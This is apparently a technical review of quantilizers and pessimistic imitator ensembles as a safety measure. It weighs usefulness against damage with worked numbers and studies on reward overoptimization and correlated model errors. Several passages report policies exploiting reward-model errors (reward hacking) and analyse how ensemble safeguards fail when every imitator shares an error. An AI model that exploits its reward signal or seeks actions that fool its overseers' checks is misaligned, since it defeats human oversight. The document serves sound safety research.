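Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks the demonstrator whenever the pessimistic probabilities leave it without an action. If those probabilities add up to 0.98 on average, it asks about 200 questions a day. At two minutes each, answering them takes nearly seven hours. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback, although their imitator asks less often as it learns. If nobody is there to answer, the system doesn't act and loses whatever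 acting would have been worth. That loss may be small when the system is recommending a restaurant but large when it is driving a car in moving traffic.

A quantilizer that abstains only when it runs out of probability asks for help far less often, but it has to include lower-scoring actions. Suppose the pessimistic probabilities add up to 0.1 and $q$ is 0.001. The quantilizer then chooses from the top 1% of the remaining probability instead of the top 0.1%. If scores follow the same bell curve as before the penalty, the average selected score falls from 3.37 standard deviations above the mean to 2.67. The loss is larger if the imitators disagree most about the highest-scoring actions.

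Using more models or selecting more strictly takes more computation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 study of averaged and pessimistic reward models, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, or 42 GPU-minutes per prompt, with a language model of only 1.4 billion parameters. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles need extra memory and computation even when their members are LoRA adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a less demanding design in which several small output layers share one network, but sharing weakens the penalty because it reduces disagreement.

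### A good action that people rarely take

Let Y be a good but unusual action that people take with probability $5\times10^{-5}$ (once in 20,000 decisions). Five imitators give it probabilities of $2\times10^{-4}$, $10^{-4}$, $5\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. X is the harmful action from the earlier example. People take it once in a billion decisions, and the same imitators give it probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $4.9\times10^{-4}$. The last column shows each rule's estimate for Y divided by its estimate for X.

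| Rule | Estimate for Y | Error for Y | Y ÷ X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ | 1.5 times too high | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 1.7 times too low | 21 |
| Second lowest of five | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2.5 times too low | 200 |
| Log-scale bound, $k=1$ | $4.6\times10^{-6}$ | 11 times too low | 140 |
| Probability-scale bound, $k=1$ | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ | 17 times too low | X gets zero |
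| Minimum | $10^{-6}$ | 50 times too low | 100 |
| WAIC score | $9.6\times10^{-7}$ | 52 times too low | 780,000 |
| Log-scale bound, $k=2$ | $7.2\times10^{-7}$ | 70 times too low | 910 |
| True human probability | $5\times10^{-5}$ | none | 50,000 |

A selector that uses the arithmetic mean gives the two actions nearly the same probability, with X slightly higher. Every penalized rule gives Y a higher probability than X. Suppose the utility function ranks X first and Y second, and $q$ is 0.001. With the true human probabilities, a quantilizer would take Y in 5% of decisions. With the minimum, it takes Y in 0.1%, so it loses 98% of Y's potential benefit.

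The minimum also separates good from bad less well here than the second-lowest estimate does. Using the second-lowest estimate cuts Y much less and doubles the ratio of Y's estimate to X's, though it leaves X's estimate at 100 times the human probability instead of 10 times. These rankings depend on the particular numbers. If the lowest estimate for Y had been $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the minimum would have cut Y only fivefold and left its estimate 1,000 times as high as X's.

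More demonstrations would correct the estimate for Y, but slowly. An imitator that gives Y a probability of $10^{-6}$ makes almost the same predictions as one that gives it $5\times10^{-5}$, because both give other actions nearly all the probability. If the second is correct, each demonstration in a comparable situation provides an average of only 0.00015 nats of evidence in its favour. Reducing the first imitator's weight a hundredfold relative to the second's takes about 31,000 demonstrations. If the two probabilities were 20% and 30%, and 30% were correct, about 160 would be enough. The penalty therefore lasts longest for rare actions, including good ones.

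### How penalty strength and $q$ trade against each other

A developer can win back Y's lost share by making $q$ smaller. Under the log-scale bound, an action's share of the selection is at most

$$\frac{\exp(m-k\sigma)}{q},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the imitators' log probabilities. Raising $k$ by one divides Y's share by $e^{\sigma_Y}$, or 6.3, and dividing $q$ by 6.3 restores it. X's share still falls, because the imitators disagree more about X than about Y. The net reduction is $e^{\sigma_X-\sigma_Y}$, or 6.6. If the imitators disagreed equally about both actions, the stronger penalty and the smaller $q$ would cancel out.

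The smaller $q$ also raises the probability of every action about which the imitators agree, and some of those actions are harmful. Suppose people make a certain slip once in a billion decisions, and the slip ranks near the top by score. If all five imitators estimate that rate correctly, no penalty for disagreement can make the slip less likely. In the table below, X and the slip each do a million units of damage, and each row sets $q$ so that the system takes Y in 5% of decisions.

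| $k$ | $1/q$ | Expected damage from X | Expected damage from the slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 2,382 | 2 | 2,384 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 361 | 11 | 372 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 55 | 69 | 124 |
| 3 | 440,000 | 8 | 440 | 448 |

With the true human probabilities, the same use of Y would lose 2 units in total. Among the imitators' settings, the best $k$ is near 2. Above that, the system does more damage by magnifying human slips than it prevents by avoiding X. A larger $k$ also requires more computation. At $k=3$, the procedure for sampled candidates needs about 2.2 million probability calculations per decision.

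The Y ÷ X column in the earlier table is therefore a better measure of a rule's tradeoff between usefulness and damage than the size of its cut, because it shows how much of X a selector must accept for a given use of Y. At 5% use of Y, X causes 500 units of damage under the minimum and about 68,000 under the arithmetic mean.

### What pessimism about rewards has cost in practice

Nobody has measured these trade-offs for imitators with known probabilities. Most of the experiments use reward models, which are learned utility functions. They penalize uncertainty about how good an action is, not about whether a person would take it. For example, several reward models may agree that an action is excellent even though no person would ever take it. The results are evidence about how much usefulness a selector loses by being pessimistic, but they don't show how well a penalty removes overestimated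 actions.

In its 2023 best-of-$n$ tests, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that the penalty did not reduce usefulness. A language model produced up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and an ensemble of five reward models chose among them. A much larger reward model stood in for true human preferences. The researchers repeated the tests with 25% of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, results still got worse as $n$ grew when answers were selected by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were selected by the minimum score or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

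Reinforcement learning against the same reward models was harder to control. The penalties reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't stop it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce performance. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger to stop the exploitation, and it significantly reduced performance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, particularly when the members were pretrained separately, but some forms of exploitation survived because every member made the same mistake.

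Theory gives a reason to expect some unavoidable loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a selector that can sample from a base distribution $D$, look up its probabilities, and score the samples with an imperfect reward model. They compare its result with that of some better policy $\pi$, using a coefficient for how well the base distribution covers that policy:

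$$C = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{D(a)}.$$

They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of such a policy by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. A policy that always takes an action with base probability $5\times10^{-5}$, as Y has in truth, has a coefficient of 20,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of only 0.01, the worst-case loss at that coefficient is at least 0.35. The rarer a good action is, the less a selector can rely on its high score, whatever penalty the selector uses.

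Their own method uses the $\chi^2$ divergence to limit how far the selected distribution moves from the base. This divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes large departures much more heavily than KL does. They prove that the method's performance is the best possible in their setting and doesn't decline as the number of samples grows. In their tests on school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-$n$ improved and then got worse, while their method levelled off.

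Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that a limit on the distribution is too conservative because it treats all equally unlikely answers alike, including good but unusual ones. Their alternative, which they call caution, lowers the scores of individual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. This needs no ensemble and adds about as much computation as scoring the answer again.

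The experiment tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of problems. The penalty had been trained only on the first set, GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best | MATH-500: 512 | BigBench-Hard: best | BigBench-Hard: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
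| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty raised the best result on every set and prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the best strategy was to ignore the reward entirely and pick the most typical answer. The reward was so poor there that a penalty overriding it could hardly reduce usefulness.

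The tests also favoured familiar answers. In one example, a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 candidates by reward, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. Correct answers to a school mathematics problem usually look alike. An action like Y doesn't have that advantage, and none of these benchmarks includes such an action.

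### Pessimism in place of the base distribution

Another approach puts the pessimism into the reward model during training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model $r$ to minimize

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta L(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ selection using $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $V_r$ is the average score $r$ gives each policy's answers. $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human preference data, and $\beta$ is a weight. Training lowers the scores of the answers the selector currently picks, unless the preference data support those scores. Without the last term, the reward model could give every answer a low score, and the selector would miss good policies.

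On a standard summarization task, best-of-$n$ selection beat human summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting distribution and still performed at least comparably to existing methods. They conclude that KL penalties exclude good policies unnecessarily.

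If a system's utility function omits some harms, removing the base distribution is riskier than these results suggest. Preference data can correct a reward model only about things the annotators compared, and the quantilizer's protection against unscored harms comes entirely from the base distribution.

The method closest in form to the pessimistic imitator comes from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). It splits a set of human preferences into equal parts and trains one policy on each, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For each answer, it takes the lowest probability that any policy gives, after applying a correction factor for each policy, and then rescales. The policies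 differ in their estimates of what people prefer, so the method is still pessimistic about utility.

Barla and colleagues' sampler works like the acceptance step in consensus sampling, except that a single policy proposes every answer. If the minimum probabilities add up to $Z$, about $\log(1/\delta)/Z$ draws give a $1-\delta$ chance of an answer. A 95% chance takes about 30 draws when $Z$ is 0.1 and 3,000 when $Z$ is 0.001. They suggest that a model could reply that it doesn't know when the sampler runs out of attempts. A faster version, which takes the minimum at each token, gave slightly worse answers but a better balance of quality and time.

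Pessimism again improved the results. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a judge preferred the token-level version to the original model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods that try to prevent over-optimization. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few rounds of training and then declined sharply.

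### Choosing the strength

Barla and colleagues adjust their penalty mainly through the number of policies. Two or three were enough to prevent the decline, and using more made the smaller models worse because each policy learned from less data. They recommend the smallest ensemble that still makes the estimate reliably pessimistic. Training every imitator on the full data avoids this problem, but adding members can still make the minimum stricter.

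Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). With 512 samples on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.2% at 0 to 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. When each weight was given its best number of samples, raising it from 0 to 0.8 gained only about 3 percentage points. The weight therefore matters most when selecting from many samples. Yu and colleagues expect the best weight to be higher where the reward model is less reliable.

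Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a default strength. They imagine an adversary who shifts belief towards the reward models with the lowest scores and pays a KL cost for doing so. If the adversary's cost has the same weight $\beta$ as the policy's KL penalty, the score to use for an action is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

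where the average runs over the reward models. As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the mean of their scores, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

The paper is purely theoretical, and test results don't clearly support the default variance multiplier. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked in the 2023 reinforcement-learning tests, the default would be 50. In the best-of-$n$ tests, which have no KL penalty, the best multiplier was 0.5.

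The variance formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1, the other two score it 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exact formula gives 0.16, but the variance formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance is hard to estimate as well. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical error of about 71% with five models. An error of that size in the variance for Y would change Y's WAIC score by a factor of 11.

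The same reasoning extends to imitators. In KL regularization, an action's log probability under the base distribution acts like a reward with weight $\beta$. Substituting $\beta\log p_i(a)$ for each reward in the formula gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of

$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{p_i(a)}\right)^{-1},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the $M$ imitators' probabilities, whatever $\beta$ is. It always lies between the minimum and $M$ times the minimum. In the running example it is $4.5\times10^{-8}$ for X and $4.6\times10^{-6}$ for Y, so it favours Y by about 100 to one, as the minimum does, while cutting Y only elevenfold. The harmonic mean is a reasonable default for a developer who finds the minimum too harsh, though it is no longer guaranteed to stay below the true probability when one imitator is right.

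In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) warn against too much conservatism. They trained a language model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then continued training it against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the periods in which the learned reward improved more than true accuracy, rose with conservatism from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

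The evidence is weak. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and for most of the training the learned reward had not outpaced accuracy. The KL penalty in the later training also grew with the level of conservatism, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to conservatism making a model's answers less varied, but the proof in their appendix suggests the opposite, and the measured variety hardly changed. The study also changed how a policy was trained and did not test a penalty at the moment of selection. It does raise the question, which selection experiments leave out, of whether a system remains safe if its developers later train it on its own cautious choices.

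### Good methods that no demonstrator would use

A deeper objection to staying near human behaviour is that a utility function can identify a good result without recognizing the steps that led to it. Somebody can tell that a program has won a chess game, or that a disease has disappeared, even if the method included steps that no person would have considered. If rewards extrapolate further than imitation does, a system that takes only plausible human actions gives up the ability to find such methods, which is the most valuable thing an AI could offer.

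Part of this loss comes from imitation itself. Even without the penalty, a quantilizer with the true human distribution never takes an action that people never take. An ordinary imitator, however, mistakenly gives some probability to many such actions, and a selector can find both brilliant and disastrous ones among them. The penalty removes both kinds, and it also suppresses actions like Y, which people do take.

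The losses multiply when a good plan needs several unusual steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps that people would each take once in 1,000 decisions, and each step is the highest-scoring action at that point. A quantilizer that used $q=0.001$ at each step and the true human probabilities would complete the plan every time. If the penalty cuts each probability fiftyfold, as the minimum does to Y, the chance of taking each step falls to one in 50, and the chance of completing all ten falls to about one in $10^{17}$.

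How much usefulness the penalty sacrifices depends on how well the utility function judges unfamiliar actions. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this for a reward model. They first learned which tokens could follow which text in the reward model's training data. When a new answer stayed within those possibilities, the reward model agreed with a stronger one about which of two answers was better 75.91% of the time. When the answer included a token outside them, agreement fell to 58.10%, where guessing would give 50%. A selector using such a reward model has little ability to pick out excellent unfamiliar answers, so it loses little by avoiding unfamiliar answers altogether.

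Dai and colleagues nevertheless criticize uncertainty penalties for also lowering the value of well-supported answers. Their own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other tokens' values unchanged, much like the filter that discards disputed actions and keeps the rest at full probability. This method would keep Y if the training data clearly supported it and exclude it otherwise.

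The objection is much stronger when the score is a reliable test. For example, a proof checker is just as accurate for a proof that no mathematician would have written. A proof on paper also has few side effects, so a human base distribution has little hidden harm to prevent. The objection is weaker for a new way to eliminate a disease, because even a reliable measure of infections wouldn't register the method's other effects.

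A system could describe an unusual action to a person and ask for approval, instead of asking what the person would do. People can often recognize a good idea that they would rarely come up with, so this could recover actions like Y. But safety would then depend on how well the person judges a proposal that a selector picked for its high score, and the guarantee based on the person's own behaviour would no longer apply.

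Cohen and colleagues concede that any method that uses KL regularization to avoid radically inhuman behaviour could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence, and that their paper "has no roadmap to A+ performance". They hope instead for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic. That improvement could come from taking some actions more often than people do. Even with the fiftyfold cut, the quantilizer at $q=0.001$ takes Y 20 times as often.

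## Can the uncertainty estimates be trusted for rare actions?

A cautious estimate protects people only if it is below the demonstrator's true probability for the actions the selector picks. Selectors mostly amplify rare actions, and demonstrations provide the least evidence about those.

### What demonstrations can establish

Suppose a person takes some action with probability $p$ in a certain kind of situation. The chance that $n$ independent demonstrations in such situations never include it is

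$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

which drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3. If an action never appears in $n$ comparable demonstrations, the 95% upper bound on its probability is therefore about $3/n$. Thirty thousand demonstrations without the action put the bound at $10^{-4}$. Three billion put it at $10^{-9}$, which is how often people take the harmful action X in the running example. Even then the developer needs the true probability to be well below $10^{-9}$, because an action with exactly that probability has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in three billion demonstrations.

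A quantilizer divides this bound by $q$, so the data alone limit an unseen action to at most $3/(nq)$ of the system's choices. With $q = 0.001$ and three million comparable demonstrations, an action that appears in none of them could still make up 0.1% of those choices.

The bound also covers only one action that the developer chooses in advance, but a selector searches through all the actions. For a million bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be about $17/n$, since $\ln(10^6/0.05)$ is 16.8. Making each bound as tight as the bound for a single action therefore takes between five and six times as many demonstrations.

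It is often unclear which demonstrations count as comparable. Hsieh and colleagues trained their robot policy on 50 demonstrations, so the $3/n$ bound would be about 6% even if all 50 were comparable. In language, almost every passage is new, so there are usually no demonstrations from exactly the same situation. The imitator has to generalize from other situations, and its estimate of any probability below $3/n$ depends on its prior or, for a neural network, on how it learned to generalize in training.

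Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) identified one such habit in *The Direction of Ignorance*. When the context says little about the next word, language models rely on how common each word is in their training text. The predicted probability is approximately proportional to the word's frequency raised to a power $\lambda$, multiplied by a term that depends on the context. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a word 10,000 times as common as another gets a hundredfold advantage from frequency alone. In their tests, $\lambda$ fell as coherent text accumulated and jumped back up when the text switched abruptly from one Wikipedia article to another. They found the same structure in four model families, ranging from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, although larger models generally relied on frequency less.

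In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator's probability for a rare action may therefore depend partly on how common the words describing the action are, which has little to do with whether the demonstrator would take it. Imitators trained on similar text would probably share this bias, so their estimates could agree without any evidence to support them.

### Testing imitators against known probabilities

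Nobody can look up a person's probability of saying a particular sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore built a demonstrator whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 language model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language. In this language, the sentence "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, and a longer one about fisheries and a financial crisis has a probability of about one in $10^{18}$.

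They then trained new models on a million sentences drawn from the language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences. The models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. One model learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly after about five passes through the data, but its errors on fresh sentences remained. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

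To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million strings, most of them ill-formed. Although the model had learned from 30 million sentences, after a number of edits it gave the strings more probability than they had in the language. It also overestimated the probability of completely random strings.

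This combination of errors is especially bad for a selector because good but unusual actions, like Y in the earlier example, get too little probability, while actions the demonstrator would hardly ever take get too much. The usual measure of a language model's quality barely reflects the second error because, like the training loss, it averages only over real sentences.

The experiment was easier than imitating people in one respect, because the demonstrator was a network of the same design as most of its imitators. But LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one, which could affect the results. The models were also small by current standards. The researchers examined each model separately, so their results don't show whether several imitators would have disagreed about the strings they overestimated.

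### Larger models

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) offers a later, indirect test on larger models. It measures surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to text, and compares the average for the model's own text with the average for human text. The two averages would be equal for a perfect imitator. Across 19 base models (models trained only to predict text) with between 0.4 and 72 billion parameters, the models' own text was more surprising, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, because once a model produces an unlikely token, it has to continue from a context unlike its training data.

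On prose, the error shrank roughly with the 0.05 power of model size, so a model a hundred times larger has only about 20% less error. On computer code, the exponent was about 0.3, so the same increase in size reduces the error by about 75%. The paper explains the difference with a simple theory in which human prose contains so many rare items that a model sees many of them only once, however much data it has. As the data grow, the share of items seen only once declines very slowly for prose and faster for code, where rare items are less common.

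Training a model to follow instructions changed the direction of the error. The largest instruction-tuned models produced text with too little variety and fitted human text less well than they did before this training. A developer who uses a chat model to imitate people may therefore get different errors from one who uses a base model.

Cao and colleagues measured overall excess randomness and didn't check the probability of any individual string. Their result fits what LeBrun and colleagues found and suggests that scale alone won't quickly correct the errors in prose.

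A low probability also doesn't distinguish between kinds of rare output. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that models gave ungrammatical sentences probabilities no lower than those of grammatical sentences that were merely odd, and gave sentences with a strange meaning even lower probabilities. These probabilities may be accurate, since people make grammatical mistakes more often than they produce some kinds of nonsense. But a probability threshold would remove ungrammatical sentences only after removing strange ones that someone might write deliberately.

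### Errors that every imitator shares

Ensembles can cope with large individual errors if the errors are independent. Suppose there are a million possible actions, and each of five imitators overestimates a tenth of them, chosen independently. The number of actions that all five overestimate is then about

$$10^6 \times 0.1^5 = 10.$$

Now suppose that 1% of each imitator's errors are shared by all five. Each imitator overestimates 100,000 actions, so these shared errors make all five overestimate the same 1,000 actions. Training five more imitators would almost eliminate the ten errors that coincide by chance, but the 1,000 shared errors would remain.

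Shared errors matter more when actions are selected for high utility. If utility scores are unrelated to the imitators' errors, the chance that the 1,000 highest-scoring actions include one on which all five imitators share an error is about 1% when there are ten such actions, and 63% when there are 1,000. The real chance could be higher, because whatever makes an action unlike the imitators' training data may also cause the utility function to score it too highly.

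Once such an action reaches the top, the penalty barely affects it. In the earlier example, five imitators gave X probabilities ranging from $10^{-8}$ to $4.9\times10^{-4}$. Suppose the probabilities are instead close together, at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times $10^{-4}$, with the same average as before. The table shows X's share of the selection with $q = 0.001$.

| Rule | When the imitators disagree | When they agree |
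|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 730 | 9.9% |
| WAIC score | 1 in 800 million | 9.7% |
| Log-scale bound, $k=1$ | 1 in 30,000 | 8.6% |
| Minimum | 1 in 100,000 | 8.0% |
| Log-scale bound, $k=2$ | 1 in 1.3 million | 7.4% |

If X does a million units of damage, the minimum now permits an expected 80,000 units per decision instead of 10. A stronger penalty isn't practical. The developer would have to set $k$ at about 80 to bring the log-scale bound for X down to its true probability of $10^{-9}$. That would also divide the probability of the ordinary action, which the imitators put between 0.20 and 0.40, by more than 300 million.

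### How correlated are the errors of real models?

The best evidence comes from language models answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

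Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. If this pattern extends to imitators, improving each member of an ensemble could reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that all members share.

Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often much more tempting than the others, so even models with nothing in common would tend to choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, most pairs of models still failed together more often than the correction predicted.

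*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Taking the minimum would catch many errors that a majority vote would miss, though, because a single dissenting model can block an error that would win the vote. In the same study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. All 15 were wrong on the remaining 1.6%. If each had erred independently on half of the questions, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%, so shared errors still make complete failure hundreds of times more common than independence would predict.

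In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied probability estimates, which are closer to what an imitator produces. Three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro measured all the errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever they knew. The direction of the errors is more informative, because all three models overestimated the events' probabilities on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

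None of these studies examined an action that people take once in a million times. They show that independent errors are a poor default assumption for separately built language models, but a developer can't tell from these results what fraction of an ensemble's overestimates its members share.

### Disagreement that shrinks in larger models

Ensemble members can also disagree too little because each one already averages over many possibilities. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrated this by grouping 24 image classifiers in different ways, from 24 single models to two groups of twelve, and measuring how much the groups' average predictions differed. As the groups grew, disagreement shrank even on images unlike the training data. If the classifiers are independent draws from the same distribution, averaging twelve of them reduces the variance to a twelfth, so larger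 groups agree more even though their classifiers have learned nothing more about the unfamiliar images.

Kirsch suspects that a wide neural network does something similar internally, by averaging over many partly separate components. In ensembles of ten small networks that classified handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, even about pictures of clothing, while their accuracy hardly changed. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but Kirsch notes other possible explanations.

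In the same experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at ranking clothing as more unfamiliar than digits. That is reassuring for a developer who only wants to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a lower confidence bound also requires the size of the disagreement to be right. If every standard deviation on the log scale halved, the ranking of actions by disagreement would stay the same, while the bound would penalize X far less.

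### False confidence away from the demonstrations

For each situation, many robot imitators predict a bell curve over possible movements, with a centre and a variance. The variance ought to grow where the imitator has no data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door. The predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. Training fits the network to the demonstrations but does nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere.

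This variance is one imitator's prediction of how much the demonstrator's behaviour varies, so it is different from disagreement between imitators. If five imitators each predict a very narrow curve but centre it on different movements, the lowest of their probabilities is close to zero for every movement, and the system abstains. If they all centre it on the same wrong movement, variance and disagreement are both low even though the imitators overestimate that movement's probability.

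Rudner and colleagues tested whether better uncertainty estimates would help reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They gave several imitators the same centre for each prediction, which was enough by itself to open the door about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. With variances from an ensemble or from dropout, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is high far from its data, it succeeded nearly every time. The ensemble reduced the collapse in variance but didn't fully prevent it.

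The failure depended on how much the demonstrations covered. In a running task with 15 demonstrations, all three methods worked well, and the Gaussian process was best. With only one demonstration, the Gaussian process did just as well, but the other two did worse.

The Gaussian process's wide curves, like the merged bell curve described earlier, help a policy explore but would be dangerous as a base distribution. A selector should instead treat the extra width as a reason to abstain.

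### Where ensembles do recognize the unfamiliar

In several of the driving and robotics experiments described earlier, disagreement predicted failure. The most striking results come from the WAIC score, which subtracts the variance of the models' log probabilities from their mean. Choi and colleagues trained five models on one kind of image and tested whether the models could tell it from other kinds. The table shows the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50.

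| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Single model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | House numbers | 7.5 | 100 |
| Photographs | Faces | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| Photographs | Photographs flipped upside down | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 42.3 | 76.6 |
| Clothing | Images built to fool a model | 0.1 | 100 |

In the first row, a single model trained on photographs severely overestimated the probability of house numbers, usually rating them more probable than the photographs themselves. The ensemble completely corrected this ranking, and did the same for images designed to fool a model. It made no difference for the flipped photographs, which a person would recognize at once. In a test on fraudulent credit-card payments, it improved the result only from 94.6 to 94.7.

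Choi and colleagues couldn't explain why the WAIC score works as well as it does. With very high-dimensional data, the most probable outcomes are not typical ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. A detector that looks for low probability would never flag it. In a simple theoretical example, the WAIC score also fails to flag the most probable outcomes, so it shouldn't flag house numbers that lie where the models' probability is highest. The researchers suggest that the probabilities assigned to images very unlike the training data may depend heavily on each model's random starting point, and would therefore differ between models.

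Without an explanation, a developer can't predict which unfamiliar actions the score will fail to flag. The table also compares whole categories of images, whereas a selector needs to find the one overestimated action among many reasonable ones. Finally, an image built to fool one model isn't designed to fool the other four. But a selector that applies a penalty keeps only the actions that every imitator rates as acceptable, so it effectively searches for actions that fool all of them.

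### Making the imitators more different

The most direct remedy for shared errors is to combine imitators that have less in common. Tieman and Markou tested a way to choose them by collecting many answers from each model to the same open-ended questions and measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. Answers that compress well together share more structure. On a scale where zero means as much shared failure as expected by chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning didn't help, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

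If diversity halved the shared errors in the earlier calculation, all five imitators would still be wrong about 500 actions, and at least one of those actions would be among the 1,000 highest-scoring actions about 40% of the time.

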